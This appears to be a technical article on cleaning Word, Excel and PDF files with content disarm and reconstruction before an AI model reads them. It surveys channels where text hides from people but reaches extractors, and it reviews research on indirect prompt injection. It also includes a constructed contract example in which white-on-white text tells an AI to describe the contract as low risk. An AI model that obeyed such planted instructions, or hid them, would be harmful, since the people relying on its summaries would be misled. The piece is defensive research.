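# Content disarm and reconstruction of documents before an AI system reads them

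## How a document reaches an AI model and where text can hide

Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) software cleans an incoming file by taking it apart and writing a new one that contains only approved elements, without first deciding whether the original was malicious. Email gateways use CDR against malware. It could also clean the contracts, CVs, invoices and reports that people now give to AI systems. The rebuilt file could leave out text that a human reader would never see but the AI system would process, including instructions that an outsider planted.

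Whether this works depends on how ordinary file formats store text and how a document gets from a file into a large language model ("the model" below), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

### Two readings of one file

A person who opens a contract in Word sees the rendered view, which is the pages as Word draws them by default. The model receives plain text, a picture of each page, or both, which another program has made from the file. A program that turns a file into text for a model is an extractor, and its output is the extracted text.

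What a person sees in a document can differ from what an extractor returns, even when nobody has hidden anything. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes a budget spreadsheet in which a cell stores 1,000,000 but displays $1,000, because its format shows figures in thousands. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors that Li tested return 1,000,000.

The content a model receives depends first on the file type. The large vendors' documentation almost uniformly describes passing only the text of Word documents to the model. OpenAI's *File inputs*, a page for developers, describes an interface that extracts only the text of .docx and .pptx files, without embedded images or charts. Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* gives the same rule for every document that is not a PDF, and Google's *Document understanding* states that Gemini receives such files as normal text, without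 charts or formatting.

For PDFs, OpenAI's interface sends both the extracted text and an image of each page to models that can process images. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes the same pairing, and Google describes Gemini as reading PDFs with "native vision". Where a product supplies both text and images, words that are invisible on the page can still reach the model through the extracted text.

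There are also exceptions that a user is unlikely to notice. According to Anthropic, Claude's app analyses text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, ChatGPT Enterprise processes a PDF differently depending on where the user uploads it. It uses a mix of text extraction and image processing for a PDF attached to a prompt, but only text retrieval for one uploaded as a project file. Text retrieval gives the model some of the text directly and stores some for later search.

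Giving the model only page images would bring its input closer to what a person sees, but at a much higher cost. Li estimates that extracting text is roughly 100 times cheaper than rendering a document and having a vision model read it, and the gap grows with every page. Extracted text is also easier to split, index and search, so extractors will probably stay in use. Li sorts their design choices into three decisions: which parts of the file to read, whether to apply display rules such as number formats, and in what order to write everything out. Extractors differ in these decisions, and across ten widely used ones Li found 31 places in Office files where at least one produced something different from what a person sees.

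### How a Word file stores text

Word (.docx), Excel (.xlsx) and PowerPoint (.pptx) files share a format called Office Open XML (OOXML). Each file is a ZIP archive containing XML files, known as parts, which hold the content in labelled elements. A manifest lists the type of each part, and relationship files record which part refers to which.

A Word document stores its body text in one main part. According to Microsoft's *Structure of a WordprocessingML document*, the body contains paragraphs, paragraphs contain runs, and runs contain the text. A run is a stretch of text with the same properties, such as formatting, so a sentence with one bold word in the middle usually has at least three runs.

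Comments, headers, footers, footnotes and endnotes are each stored in a separate part, and so are document properties such as the title and author. Microsoft's *Overview of the XML file formats in the 2007 Office system* presents this separation as a convenience for developers, who can remove a file's properties by deleting a single part. It also makes CDR tools easier to build. But a program that extracts text from only the main part will miss the footer, and its output will still look complete.

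A channel is a place in a file format where text can sit. OOXML, whose specification runs to more than 5,000 pages, has many channels. Besides the parts just named, Li lists tables, text boxes, shape names, alternative text for images, slide masters, sheet names and spreadsheet formulas.

The format also stores words separately from the rules for displaying them. One run property makes Word hide the run in its default view. Another sets the text colour, and readers can't see white text on a white page. In both cases the words sit in an ordinary text element, so an extractor that collects text elements and ignores their properties returns the invisible words unmarked among the visible ones.

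Most text outside the rendered view has a legitimate purpose. Alternative text describes an image to someone who uses a screen reader. Speaker notes are for the presenter. When change tracking is on, Word keeps deleted words so that the other side can accept or reject the deletion. Hidden text in the narrow sense is not rare, so its presence alone is poor evidence of an attack. Li found it in 7% of 1,000 real Word documents sampled from an established research corpus and government open-data portals.

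### How a PDF page stores text

A PDF page is closer to a set of drawing instructions than to a text. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that the file holds commands that place character codes at given coordinates in a given font, and the font supplies the shape to draw for each code. A PDF viewer can draw the page from these alone, without working out that a particular shape is the letter R.

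An extractor has to work out which character each code stands for. It first looks for a table in the file that maps codes to characters. If there is no table, it uses the names that the font gives to its shapes, and if those are missing too, it may treat the raw code as the character. Extractors handle these fallbacks differently. The table is independent of the shapes, so a page can display one word while the table yields another. PDF also lets a file's author attach replacement text to a passage, which helps screen readers and copy-and-paste. Extractors that support this feature return the replacement text instead of the words on the page.

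A PDF can also hide text by simpler means. The format has a text mode that draws nothing, and text can also lie beyond the edge of the page, sit under another object, or match the background colour. In each case the character codes remain in the file, and many extractors read them.

Text can also be extracted in the wrong order. The sequence of drawing commands in a PDF often reflects how a program generated the file, and may not match the sequence in which a person reads it. Liu and Ming show a grid of two columns and three rows that a person reads row by row, as A, B, C, D, E, F. The file stores the left column first, so an extractor that follows the file's order returns A, C, E, B, D, F. The output includes every visible letter but loses the relations between the columns.

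Liu and Ming do not consider this a defect in PDF. The format is older than language models, and its parallel paths serve search and accessibility well. The PDF standard does not require the drawn page and the extracted text to agree, and Liu and Ming report that deployed systems do not enforce agreement either. Some products avoid the problem by rendering each page and recovering the text from the image, so the model and the person start from the same pixels. But a product may not do this for every document. On one commercial web service, Liu and Ming found that text-layer content was absent for short PDFs but reappeared for longer ones, probably because the service had switched to text extraction.

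### Indirect prompt injection

Text that only the model receives can do harm because models do not reliably treat documents purely as information. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing, but the paper showed that an outsider without direct access to the system could steer it by leaving text in material the system would read. In one test, Bing Chat, running in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, could read the web page the user had open, and instructions on that page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

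*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) emphasizes authority in its definition: the instructions influence the system although their source has no legitimate authority to direct it. This fits documents well, since a supplier can state its terms in a draft contract but has no authority to direct the buyer's software.

Microsoft gives two reasons in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025) why a model may mistake text in a file for a request. First, developers train current models to follow instructions in ordinary language, which is what makes them useful. Second, when a user asks for a summary of a document, the application combines the request and the document's text into one input for the model. Nothing in that input forces the model to treat the request as an instruction and the document as material to summarize.

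Databases had a similar problem called "SQL injection", in which an attacker typed commands into a form field and the database ran them. Developers stopped it with queries that separate commands from data so strictly that the database never runs the contents of a field as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no such fix exists for language models, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. In the post's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and one candidate's CV contains hidden text asking for approval. Such attacks are less likely to succeed if the model is trained to give less weight to instructions inside documents, or if external text is marked as external, but David C thinks neither measure is likely to stop them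 entirely.

That is why removing planted text before the model reads it is attractive. But the same post recommends that designers put more effort into limiting what the system can do than into keeping malicious content away from the model, and this advice applies to CDR as it does to any other filter. Injections can be visible, so a method that removes all hidden text can still miss some of them. Microsoft points out that even a plain .txt file can carry one. Hidden text can also do harm without being an instruction. In one of Li's tests, the hidden words only made the false claim that a company held a security certificate.

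### A constructed example: a supplier's contract

In an invented example, a supplier sends a buyer the latest Word draft of a service agreement after several rounds of negotiation. A manager at the buyer reads it in Word, finds it acceptable, then uploads it to an AI assistant and asks for a summary of the liability and price terms.

The liability clause makes the supplier liable for losses up to a fixed sum. The supplier has deleted the words "including losses caused by subcontractors" from the clause as a tracked change, which nobody has yet accepted or rejected. The buyer's lawyer has attached a comment to the clause objecting to the deletion. Further down, white text on the white page instructs any AI system to describe the contract as low risk. The footer limits yearly price increases to 3%. One of the document properties contains a claim that the buyer's legal department has already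 approved the terms.

Suppose that the assistant uses a simple extractor, one that reads the main part of the file and little else.

| Item in the file | What the manager sees in Word | What a simple extractor might return |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked deletion in the liability clause | The words struck through, or only a mark in the margin, depending on Word's review settings | The deleted words as if they still stood, or nothing, depending on the extractor |
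| Lawyer's comment | A note beside the clause, or an icon for one | Nothing, if it skips the comments part |
| White-on-white instruction | Blank space | The full instruction, as ordinary text |
| Price limit in the footer | The limit, at the foot of the page | Nothing |
| Text in a document property | Nothing, unless the manager opens the file's properties | Nothing, unless the tool also returns metadata |

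Strong evidence supports the footer row, though it may look like the least alarming of the five. Li found that python-docx and unstructured, two common extractors, drop Word footers. Li then gave three current models the extracted text of a pump manual whose maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, appeared only in the footer. When asked for the limit, all three said the manual did not state one, in ten out of ten trials. When the limit appeared in the body of the document, they gave it correctly every time. The manager in the example would probably get a fluent summary that left out the price limit and gave no sign that anything was missing.

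Cutting the file down to its main text would make this contract worse, because it would keep the instruction in white text and remove the price limit and the lawyer's objection, which are stored outside the main text. A useful rebuild requires a separate decision about each item, and the right decision is unclear for some of them, especially the deleted words. Can software rebuild the contract so that the manager and the model read the same text, and how much of what the buyer needs would be lost?

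## Content disarm and reconstruction as a malware defence

Existing CDR software follows much the same steps that a rebuild for an AI system would need. Its rules about what to keep are different because its makers designed them to stop malware, and those rules determine what happens to the white-on-white instruction in the supplier's contract.

### Where CDR came from

An antivirus scanner checks a file for signs of known malware. A sandbox opens the file on an isolated machine and records what it does. ISACA's *Case Study*, which describes how one company came to buy CDR, classes both as detection because they inspect content or behaviour to judge whether a file is dangerous. Both therefore fail when malware looks or behaves like something harmless. Attackers can vary malicious code from copy to copy so that no known sign matches, and some malware does nothing in a sandbox.

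CDR can stop both known and previously unknown attacks by rebuilding the file without the part that carries the attack, so it doesn't need to judge whether the file is malicious.

One early system came from Plasan, an Israeli armour manufacturer. In the mid-2000s Plasan had to meet strict US Department of Defense security rules while it supported American military operations in Iraq, and it could not find a ready-made product that met them. Its IT staff built a system that took apart files entering the internal network and removed malicious code. In 2013 the kibbutz that owns Plasan set up a company, Sasa Software, to sell it. Vendors now offer CDR for email gateways, web downloads, file servers and the kiosks that check USB sticks at the entrance to a secure site.

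Governments had a similar need wherever a secret network had to accept files from a less trusted one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) notes that defence and intelligence bodies have long used technology for such transfers, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) requires a "cross domain solution", a system of security controls for this purpose, between any SECRET or TOP SECRET network and networks in other security domains. Another Australian control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *ISM-1287*, requires content sanitisation for files that cross such a boundary in either direction.

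### One file, step by step

Suppose the supplier's contract also contains an embedded object that can start a script, and the buyer's email gateway runs a CDR tool on every attachment.

The tool first identifies the file's type. A name like contract.docx does not prove that a file is a Word document, so the tool examines the contents. A real .docx file is a ZIP archive that contains a manifest and the other expected parts. *Content Filtering* (2025), a chapter of the security manual that New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) publishes for government agencies, recommends checking both the file extension and the header, and accepting only the types that the agency's work requires. If the file is an archive, the agency should extract and check every file inside it. The tool needs limits on memory and disk space during extraction, because an attacker can build an archive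 that exhausts them. The tool should block any file it cannot inspect.

Next the tool parses the file, reading it into a structure that software can check piece by piece, here down to single runs.

The tool then checks each element against two sets of rules. The first comes from the format specification. GCSB's examples of such validation are checking that a numeric field contains only numbers, that a value has an acceptable length, and that an XML document matches a strictly defined schema. The second is the organisation's own policy, which can forbid things the specification allows. For example, macros are a legitimate feature of Office files, but many organisations do not want to receive them by email. Validation uses an allow list, so the tool excludes anything that is not explicitly permitted.

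The tool then drops the embedded object and any other active content the policy forbids, writes a new file from what remains, and sends it to the manager. In the workflow for OPSWAT's Deep CDR product, the original goes into quarantine. Keeping the original matters because the rebuild may have removed something the recipient needs. GCSB recommends a formal process for such exceptions and requires a trusted person other than the sender to approve any suspicious file before its release.

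Writing a new file can remove malicious content without first identifying it, unlike deleting known bad parts from the old file. Images are the simplest example. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) deals with files that are valid in more than one format, such as an image that another program will accept as a different type of file. The foreign content can sit before or after the image data, or in the areas that the image format reserves for comments. The paper's tool, ImSan, loads the image into a standard imaging library and saves a new copy with nothing in any of those places, so it doesn't need to detect the foreign content.

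Malware can hide in an image's pixel values, so it can survive even when the rest of the file is discarded. *Open Image Content Disarm And Reconstruction* (Belkind, Dubin and Dvir, 2023) describes a method that extracts the image data, discards the rest of the file, and slightly alters the pixels while trying to keep the image quality high. This small change to legitimate content is meant to damage hidden content that the method cannot identify. The same approach would not work for the text of a contract, where changing a few characters at random could change a price.

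### Three levels, and two stricter designs

Products differ in how much of the original they try to preserve. The usual classification has three levels:

- Conversion turns the file into a flat PDF. "Flat" here means a PDF without active content, which may still contain text.
- Stripping removes active content and keeps the original file type.
- Rebuilding validates the whole file and writes it again in the same format, with the aim of keeping its functions intact. Glasswall, another vendor, promises "fully functioning files" from this method.

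GCSB considers conversion more secure than what it calls sanitisation, which removes or alters active content and leaves the rest as intact as possible. It reasons that changing the format separates the data from its presentation, which often removes an exploit or disrupts it enough to make it useless. The manual suggests converting Word documents to PDFs, PowerPoint presentations to series of JPEG images, Excel spreadsheets to comma-separated values, and PDFs to plain text. It recommends sanitisation where conversion is not appropriate. Conversion would often be unsuitable for a buyer who is still negotiating a contract, because the lawyer needs a Word file to edit.

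Content threat removal is a stricter variant of CDR. Ordinary CDR can copy approved pieces of the old file into the new one, but content threat removal delivers none of the original data, even if the file is harmless. It extracts the business information, discards the file, and creates new data to carry that information. Deep Secure, a vendor of this approach, calls the stages "extract, verify and build", where the verify stage checks that the extracted information is well structured. The company also claims that earlier CDR products all relied on detection to some degree. It competes with those products, but the published research below suggests the claim has some basis. Software cannot extract business information from executable code, so content threat removal does not suit most web pages, which consist largely of code.

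Britain's NCSC uses a similar idea in its standard design pattern for high-risk transfers, which is meant to import information from an untrusted source without importing malware. Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a sales document, summarises the pattern as turning complex file formats into simple ones, verifying the syntax and semantics of the result, and preventing active code from running at the destination. Simple formats help because a small program can check them completely. But semantic checks work best on fields with a narrow meaning, such as dates and amounts. A liability clause and an instruction to an AI system are both free text, so a check of the data's structure cannot distinguish them.

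Dangerzone takes simplification further than any of these. The Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains this free, open-source program, mainly for journalists and others who must open documents from strangers. It opens the document in an isolated container without network access, converts it to a PDF if necessary, and turns each page into raw pixels. It then builds a new PDF from the pixels alone. Raw pixels are little more than a width, a height and a list of colours, which leaves no place for a script. The user can make the new PDF searchable with optical character recognition (OCR), which reads the words from the page images. The result is always a PDF, so a person can read the contract safely but cannot continue negotiating in the same Word file.

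### How well it works against malware

Vendors have sold CDR for years, but there is little research on it. Ran Dubin's *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of RTF Files a Zero File Trust Methodology* (2023), published in a leading journal on information forensics, notes that earlier work stressed the importance of CDR without discussing in detail how it works, how effective it is or what its drawbacks are. Dubin built DeepCDR for Rich Text Format (RTF), an older document format that attackers often exploit. He ran it on a well-known dataset and measured whether the output files were valid, how often the system prevented the attack, and how much rebuilding degraded the document's appearance. DeepCDR disarmed the malicious components, and the rebuilt files remained usable.

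These are the right things to measure, since a tool that deletes everything would have a perfect prevention rate. However, the study covers only RTF. Dubin argues that this is unavoidable because CDR depends on understanding how a format works, and formats differ so much that each needs its own solution. Good results with RTF are therefore weak evidence that CDR would work as well on .docx or PDF files.

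Results for other formats are more mixed. A CDR system for PDFs rebuilt 90% of the malicious files in its test and quarantined the other 10%, which were encrypted or had abnormal structures. Quarantine stops the attack but leaves the recipient without a document. *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of Microsoft Office OLE files* (2024) tested a system for the older binary formats of Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The system disarmed "most of the threats", which is useful but weaker than the guarantees that vendors advertise. Both the harmless and the malicious files kept working and stayed similar to the originals.

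Scores are higher in commercial tests. SE Labs' *Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)* describes a test in which the laboratory hid threats in Office documents, web pages and archives, then checked how well OPSWAT's Deep CDR removed them. OPSWAT reports a score of 100% for protection and accuracy in that test, and another 100% rating from SecureIQ Lab. OPSWAT's *Prevention-first file security* adds a 100% sanitisation rate from AV-Comparatives, which designed its own method and also checked whether the rebuilt files stayed usable. The threats in that test included macros, embedded executables and nested archives. These results are good evidence that the product removes known kinds of active content, but they do not show whether it removes a sentence of ordinary text.

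*Content Disarm and Reconstruction of Microsoft Office OLE files*, the study of older Office files, added a method for converting detection rules, which security researchers write to recognise particular attacks, into rules for disarming files. It explains that such rules are necessary when the weakness lies in the program that reads the file, a finding that matters more for AI than the scores do. A file can follow its specification perfectly and still cause harm when a vulnerable program opens it.

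OPSWAT gives the example of a flaw in how Word handled the font tables of RTF files, which researchers disclosed in 2023. By default, Deep CDR removes font tables that list more than 4,096 fonts, though customers can change this setting. The tool does not judge whether a file is an attack, but someone had to learn that large font tables were dangerous before anyone would think to write the rule.

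A language model is also vulnerable if it follows instructions planted in a document. CDR can remove only the content its rules already cover, and today's rules come from experience with malware.

### Valid content and visible content

A malware policy checks whether an element is well formed and whether it can run or trigger something. The white-on-white instruction passes both checks because the specification allows its text and colour, and the instruction contains nothing to execute.

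Li argues that CDR in general targets malformed or active content, so it lets through a valid document that misleads a model. Li did not test this on any CDR product, and a product could have extra rules, but the conclusion follows from what each operation does. The table shows how the operations affect the contract if the policy covers only active content.

| Treatment | Embedded object with a script | White-on-white instruction |
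|---|---|---|
| Conversion to a PDF that keeps the text | Removed | Survives as white characters, which many extractors read |
| Conversion to plain text | Removed | Survives, without the colour that made it invisible |
| Stripping of active content | Removed | Survives unchanged |
| Rebuilding in Word format | Removed | Survives as a newly written, valid run |
| Content threat removal | Removed | Survives if the extraction step collects all body text |
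| Conversion to page images, as in Dangerzone | Removed | Removed, since it leaves no mark on the page |

Converting documents to plain text, which New Zealand's manual recommends for PDFs, is an excellent defence against malware because a plain text file cannot hold an embedded script. But unless the converter checks whether text is visible, it keeps the hidden sentence and discards the only evidence that anyone hid it. The manager could then find the sentence by reading the text file. If the file goes directly to the assistant, the conversion gives the buyer no protection against the planted instruction.

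Content threat removal could have a similar side effect. If the tool extracts the words and writes them into a new Word file with standard formatting, the white sentence may come out black. That would make the attack visible but would not stop the model from reading it. If the tool treats colour as part of the business information, the sentence will still be white in the new file.

An obvious remedy, a rule against white text, is harder to write than a rule against macros, because a macro can be identified wherever it sits in the file, whereas the visibility of text depends on its surroundings. White words on a dark background are legible. Li's own defence, a program called Prism that reconstructs what a person sees, removes white text only if the page background is also white. To apply even this simple rule, software has to check what lies behind the words, which enforcing a malware policy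 never required.

A cruder rule would remove whole channels that can hide text. This is easy to implement and would stop some attacks, but people constantly use these channels for legitimate purposes. Li found speaker notes in 71% of 312 real presentations, so a gateway that deleted all speaker notes would change most of the presentations that passed through it, usually without removing any attack.

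Other filters do not solve the problem either. GCSB's manual lists keyword searches, which look for words that may indicate classified or inappropriate material. An organisation could search for phrases that address an AI system, but it would have to recognise the attack, and attackers can rephrase a sentence more easily than they can rewrite malware. The manual also lists human inspection for content that automated systems miss, but an inspector who opens the contract in Word will see the same blank space as the manager.

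### What the settings cover

CDR tools are configurable, so the same product might leave hidden text in place in one organisation and remove it in another. A buyer needs to know what a product can remove besides active content, and what it removes by default.

Official guidance most clearly supports the removal of metadata. GCSB's examples of sanitisation include removing document properties from Office files, JavaScript from PDFs and camera data from JPEG images. GCSB also describes checking files for metadata before their release, which protects the sender's secrets rather than the recipient's AI system. Removing the document properties from the incoming contract would delete the false claim of legal approval but leave the instruction in white text.

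Product literature is less specific about the other channels. OPSWAT's *What Is Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)?* says that CDR neutralises macros, JavaScript actions in PDFs, steganography (data concealed inside other data, typically in the pixels of an image), objects that exploit weaknesses in file readers, and disguised or changing payloads. It does not list comments, tracked changes or hidden text. OPSWAT's datasheet for Deep CDR mentions the removal of "out-of-policy elements" and offers policies that customers can tailor. Those policies might cover comments or hidden text, but the datasheet's wording does not establish that such rules exist or that the default configuration applies them. Neither that wording nor OPSWAT's claim that Deep CDR is "completely necessary" for files that AI systems read is enough for a buyer to infer protection.

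Word's own Document Inspector is closer to what the buyer needs for the contract. It can find and remove comments, tracked changes, document properties and text formatted as hidden. Microsoft designed it for cleaning documents before they are sent to others, and it does not run on incoming files unless someone starts it. It also does not detect white text on a white page, so running it on the contract could remove the lawyer's comment but leave the planted instruction in place.

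Testing is the reliable way to learn what a given configuration does. To find out which channels extractors read, Li placed a unique, harmless string in each one and searched the output for it. An organisation can test its CDR gateway the same way, using a document with marker strings in a comment, a tracked deletion, the footer, the document properties, text formatted as hidden, and white text. The footer string should survive, and the organisation decides whether the comment string should too. The tester has to search the rebuilt file's XML as well as view the file in Word, because a surviving white string would still be invisible there.

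## Deciding what counts as visible content

Before a CDR tool can remove hidden text from the supplier's contract, someone has to define what counts as visible. The definition should match what the manager sees on the page and be exact enough for software to apply, but even an exact definition leaves some text in doubt.

### Soundness and completeness

Liu and Ming define a faithful result by comparing two sets of claims. For a document D, V(D) contains the claims that a person can see, and X(D) contains the claims in the text that an extractor produces for the model. The extracted text should have two properties:

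- Soundness: X(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
- Completeness: X(D) leaves out no claim in V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of the user's task.

A claim is material if its presence, absence or contradiction changes the answer to a question about the document or the facts that belong in its summary. Differences in fonts and line breaks are rarely material. In the contract, the false statement of legal approval in the document properties violates soundness, and an extract without the 3% price limit violates completeness. Liu and Ming wrote the definitions for false claims, but soundness extends naturally to the white-on-white instruction, since the manager cannot see it either and it could also change the answer.

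Which details matter depends on the task. A contract's price limit matters to a question about cost but not to one about which country's law applies. A gateway cleans the contract before anyone asks a question, so it cannot use the question to decide which details to drop. In practice, it has to keep nearly all the visible text.

Deleting hidden text can improve only soundness, because it can't restore a footer that the extractor skipped. An empty file would be perfectly sound, even though it would omit all the visible text. A dump of all the text in every XML part would omit very little, but it would include the planted instruction. A vendor's figure for how much hidden text its product removes therefore doesn't measure completeness.

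Deleting hidden text does not guarantee soundness either, since extracted text can contradict the page even when the file contains no hidden text. In the budget spreadsheet described earlier, a visible cell stores 1,000,000 but displays $1,000. Liu and Ming found similar cases in PDFs, where a filter for hidden text has nothing to remove.

An extractor still has to read the rebuilt file. It can't return the white sentence if the gateway deleted it, but some extractors skip footers and would lose the footer even if the gateway kept it. So a CDR tool that writes a new Word file can keep content from the model, but it can't ensure that the model receives everything else unless it moves the footer into the body or supplies the model's text itself.

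A buyer should not rely on an extractor to skip hidden content, because that behaviour can change with an update. In *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, a study of Office files, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two releases of the converter pandoc on a text box positioned off the page. Version 3.8.3 missed the box every time, but version 3.10 always returned it.

### Which view to compare with

Both properties depend on what a person sees, which depends on that person's settings. Microsoft explains that Word users can choose to display hidden text, which then appears with a light grey underline. The standard's definition of hidden text, reproduced in Microsoft's *Vanish Class*, also allows for application settings that force the text to appear. The comparison therefore needs a fixed view, and the default is the sensible choice because most readers see it.

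Even "default view" has more than one meaning. Li uses print layout in Word, the sheet view in Excel and the slide show in PowerPoint, while Liu and colleagues use the default editing view in all three. They therefore disagree about the header of an Excel worksheet, which appears on printed pages but not in Excel's normal editing view. Liu and colleagues treat it as invisible, so an extractor that returns it exposes unseen text. Li treats it as visible, so an extractor that skips it drops content the reader has. Either choice is reasonable, but an organisation has to make one before it can configure or test a rebuild.

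The studies also differ on white text on a white page. Liu and colleagues exclude it from their catalogue, along with extremely small text and text underneath other objects, because Office still draws all three. Li counts white-on-white text as invisible. Li's choice suits CDR better, since a human reader sees blank space whether or not Word has drawn white letters there.

### What ten extractors expose and drop

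Li measured how the output of ten widely used open-source extractors differs from the default view. OOXML defines thousands of elements and attributes, too many to check by hand, so Li first analysed source code to find which ones the extractors' underlying libraries can read. Standard code analysis misses most of these because many libraries list the XML names in separate declarations. For python-pptx, a common PowerPoint library, it found two readable elements, while Li's analysis, which interprets the declarations, found 179.

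An extractor may return only part of what its library can read, so Li also tested the output directly, using documents with the marker strings described earlier. Li labelled each marker's location as visible or invisible in the default view. The extractor had exposed unseen content if its output included a marker from an invisible location, and had dropped or altered text if a marker from a visible location was missing. Li confirmed that the missing markers were in the file by dumping the raw text of every XML part.

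Of the 31 channels where at least one extractor diverged, 19 exposed content that a person could not see and 12 dropped content that a person could. PowerPoint accounted for ten of the 19, including speaker notes, hidden slides and text beyond the edge of the slide. Word accounted for eight of the 12, including headers, footnotes and text boxes. Excel accounted for five of the 19 and three of the 12.

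Li's counts for the six Word extractors show how the two kinds of error relate:

| Word extractor | Invisible channels returned | Visible channels dropped |
|---|---|---|
| python-docx | 1 | 6 |
| unstructured | 1 | 6 |
| Docling | 1 | 4 |
| docx2python | 2 | 4 |
| markitdown | 2 | 3 |
| Apache Tika | 3 | 1 |

Extractors that keep more of the visible content also tend to return more of the hidden content, because these tools differ mostly in how much of the file they read. The counts weight every channel equally, although losing a footer that states a safety limit could do far more harm than exposing an image description.

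Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method. They used a language model to search the OOXML specification for constructs that could make Office and an extractor present different content. The search produced 639 candidates, which they narrowed to 21 mechanisms by building test files, checking them in Office, running 13 extraction tools, and removing duplicates and out-of-scope cases. markitdown returned unseen text for 17 of the 21 and Apache Tika for 16, while python-docx did so for only one of the eight that occur in Word files. Liu and colleagues warn that such narrow tools can look safer simply because they leave so much out. Their test can't show what is left out, since it records only whether the unseen text appears, but Li's table lists six dropped channels for python-docx.

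Changing the extractor helps much less with spreadsheets. For five of the 12 Excel mechanisms, all eight tools that handle spreadsheets returned the text or value that Excel does not show. Most tools read the same grid of cells, which includes hidden cells and stored values.

Li's total of 31 depends on the chosen view and covers only the extractors and locations Li tested. Commercial assistants may use other software. Marker strings show only whether text arrives, so Li tested separately whether it arrives in the right order and with the right value.

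### How Prism reconstructs the visible text

Li's defence, Prism, is based on the observation that the OOXML specification fixes most of what Office displays. A program can apply those rules to the file without drawing the page. Li writes the process as a chain of five operations, where C(f) is the text that Prism reconstructs from file f:

`C(f) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(f)))))`

The innermost operation runs first.

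1. *Atoms* collects the units of text, such as runs, cells and positioned objects, from all the relevant parts of the file. This step picks up the contract's footer.
2. *Visible* removes units that the default view hides, including hidden runs, hidden rows, and white text on a white page.
3. *Display* converts stored values into the form that the reader sees.
4. *Order* arranges the units where the specification defines an order, as it does for the paragraphs of a Word document.
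5. *Serialize* joins the remaining units into text.

The second step needs to check the document's styles as well as its runs for the hidden property. According to *Vanish Class*, a run that does not set this property itself inherits it from the styles, so a tool that checks only the run would keep text that a style has hidden.

The order of steps matters too. In one of Li's test files, a hidden run containing "un" comes directly before the visible word "authorized". All six Word extractors in the study join adjacent runs without a space, so an extractor that includes the hidden run returns "unauthorized", an ordinary word that no filter would flag. Prism removes the hidden run before joining the rest and returns "authorized".

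Floating text boxes in Word are harder to handle because the specification does not fully determine where they appear on the page. Prism groups boxes whose vertical positions are within about six points (1/12 of an inch) of each other into one line and reads it from left to right. Li calls this a heuristic, since a person may also read boxes that are further apart as one line.

Where the file leaves layout undecided, Prism uses a slower component, the render oracle, which draws the document with two separately developed programs, LibreOffice and Apple Quick Look. A vision model then transcribes each image in reading order, and Prism compares the transcripts. If they agree, Prism uses their order; otherwise it reports the passage as ambiguous. The oracle does not affect values or visibility, which the five steps have already fixed. Li keeps it separate because one of the two programs misreads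 the number format in the budget spreadsheet.

The manager uses Microsoft Office, not either of these programs. Li acknowledges that two renderers may share assumptions or errors, so their agreement is good evidence, but not proof, of what PowerPoint shows.

Prism can replace an application's extractor, or it can compare the existing extractor's output with its own and report hidden content, omissions, wrong formats and changes in order. Either way, it produces text or warnings, not a new Office file. A CDR tool could decide what is visible in the same way when it writes a new .docx file, but it would also have to preserve the formatting and structure that the buyer's lawyer needs for editing.

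### Tests, costs and limits

Prism reproduced the human view of all five attack documents that Li built. Li then created 28 more, seven for each of four mechanisms: hidden text, omitted headers and footers, number formats, and hidden word prefixes. An ordinary extractor's output differed from the human view on all 28, while Prism's output matched it every time. Three current language models given both versions of the text answered misleadingly in all 84 trials with ordinary extraction and in none of the 84 with Prism.

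This is strong evidence that Prism handles those four mechanisms even when the wording, values and locations vary, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar mechanisms, because Li chose the 28 documents from those that Prism's rules already cover. In a broader check using the marker documents, Prism returned no text from any of the 17 invisible Word and Excel channels and recovered all ten visible Word channels.

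Li tested the render oracle on 26 slide layouts. Eight were attacks on reading order, and six were harmless layouts with several rows and an obvious order. The oracle recovered the correct order in all 14. The other 12 used overlapping boxes, rotation and similar features that renderers may treat differently. The two programs disagreed on only one of these, a slide with two fully overlapping boxes, and Prism flagged it. They agreed on the other 11, but those layouts had no single correct order, so the agreement does not demonstrate accuracy.

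To measure false alarms, Li ran the checking mode on 193 harmless documents, and it flagged five (2.6%). Several of the flags pointed to real differences, such as text outside the visible area of a slide. The rate in a company's mail could be higher, because the documents came from a collection for testing Apache POI, a software library that reads Office files. The low number of flags may also partly reflect incomplete checking, since 83 of the documents were presentations and Prism's fast component does not yet cover their content channels.

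The five steps take about 0.5 milliseconds per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown and about 12 seconds for the render oracle. Few spreadsheets and about a fifth of Word documents contain the text boxes or drawings that may require the oracle, but nearly every presentation has several positioned text boxes. A 12-second delay is acceptable for one email attachment, but processing an archive of 10,000 presentations one at a time would take about 33 hours.

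In a separate test, text in a 0.5-point font, far too small to read, still got past the five steps. It also got past a version of the oracle that read the text layer of a PDF instead of an image. Li's actual oracle reads images and might not pick up such text, but Li has not tested this. Text in the same colour as a background picture is a similar problem. The specification determines that an application should draw these words, but it has no rule about what people can see. A minimum font size would catch the 0.5-point text, but a high minimum would also delete legitimate small print that a reader can enlarge.

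Prism also does not yet cover chart text or print headers in Excel. Li excluded older binary Office formats, encrypted files and images from the study. The checking mode ignores changes in the order of whole lines, because flagging them would produce too many false alarms on harmless slides. It can therefore miss an attack on reading order in which each text box is a separate line.

### Cases that the specification largely settles

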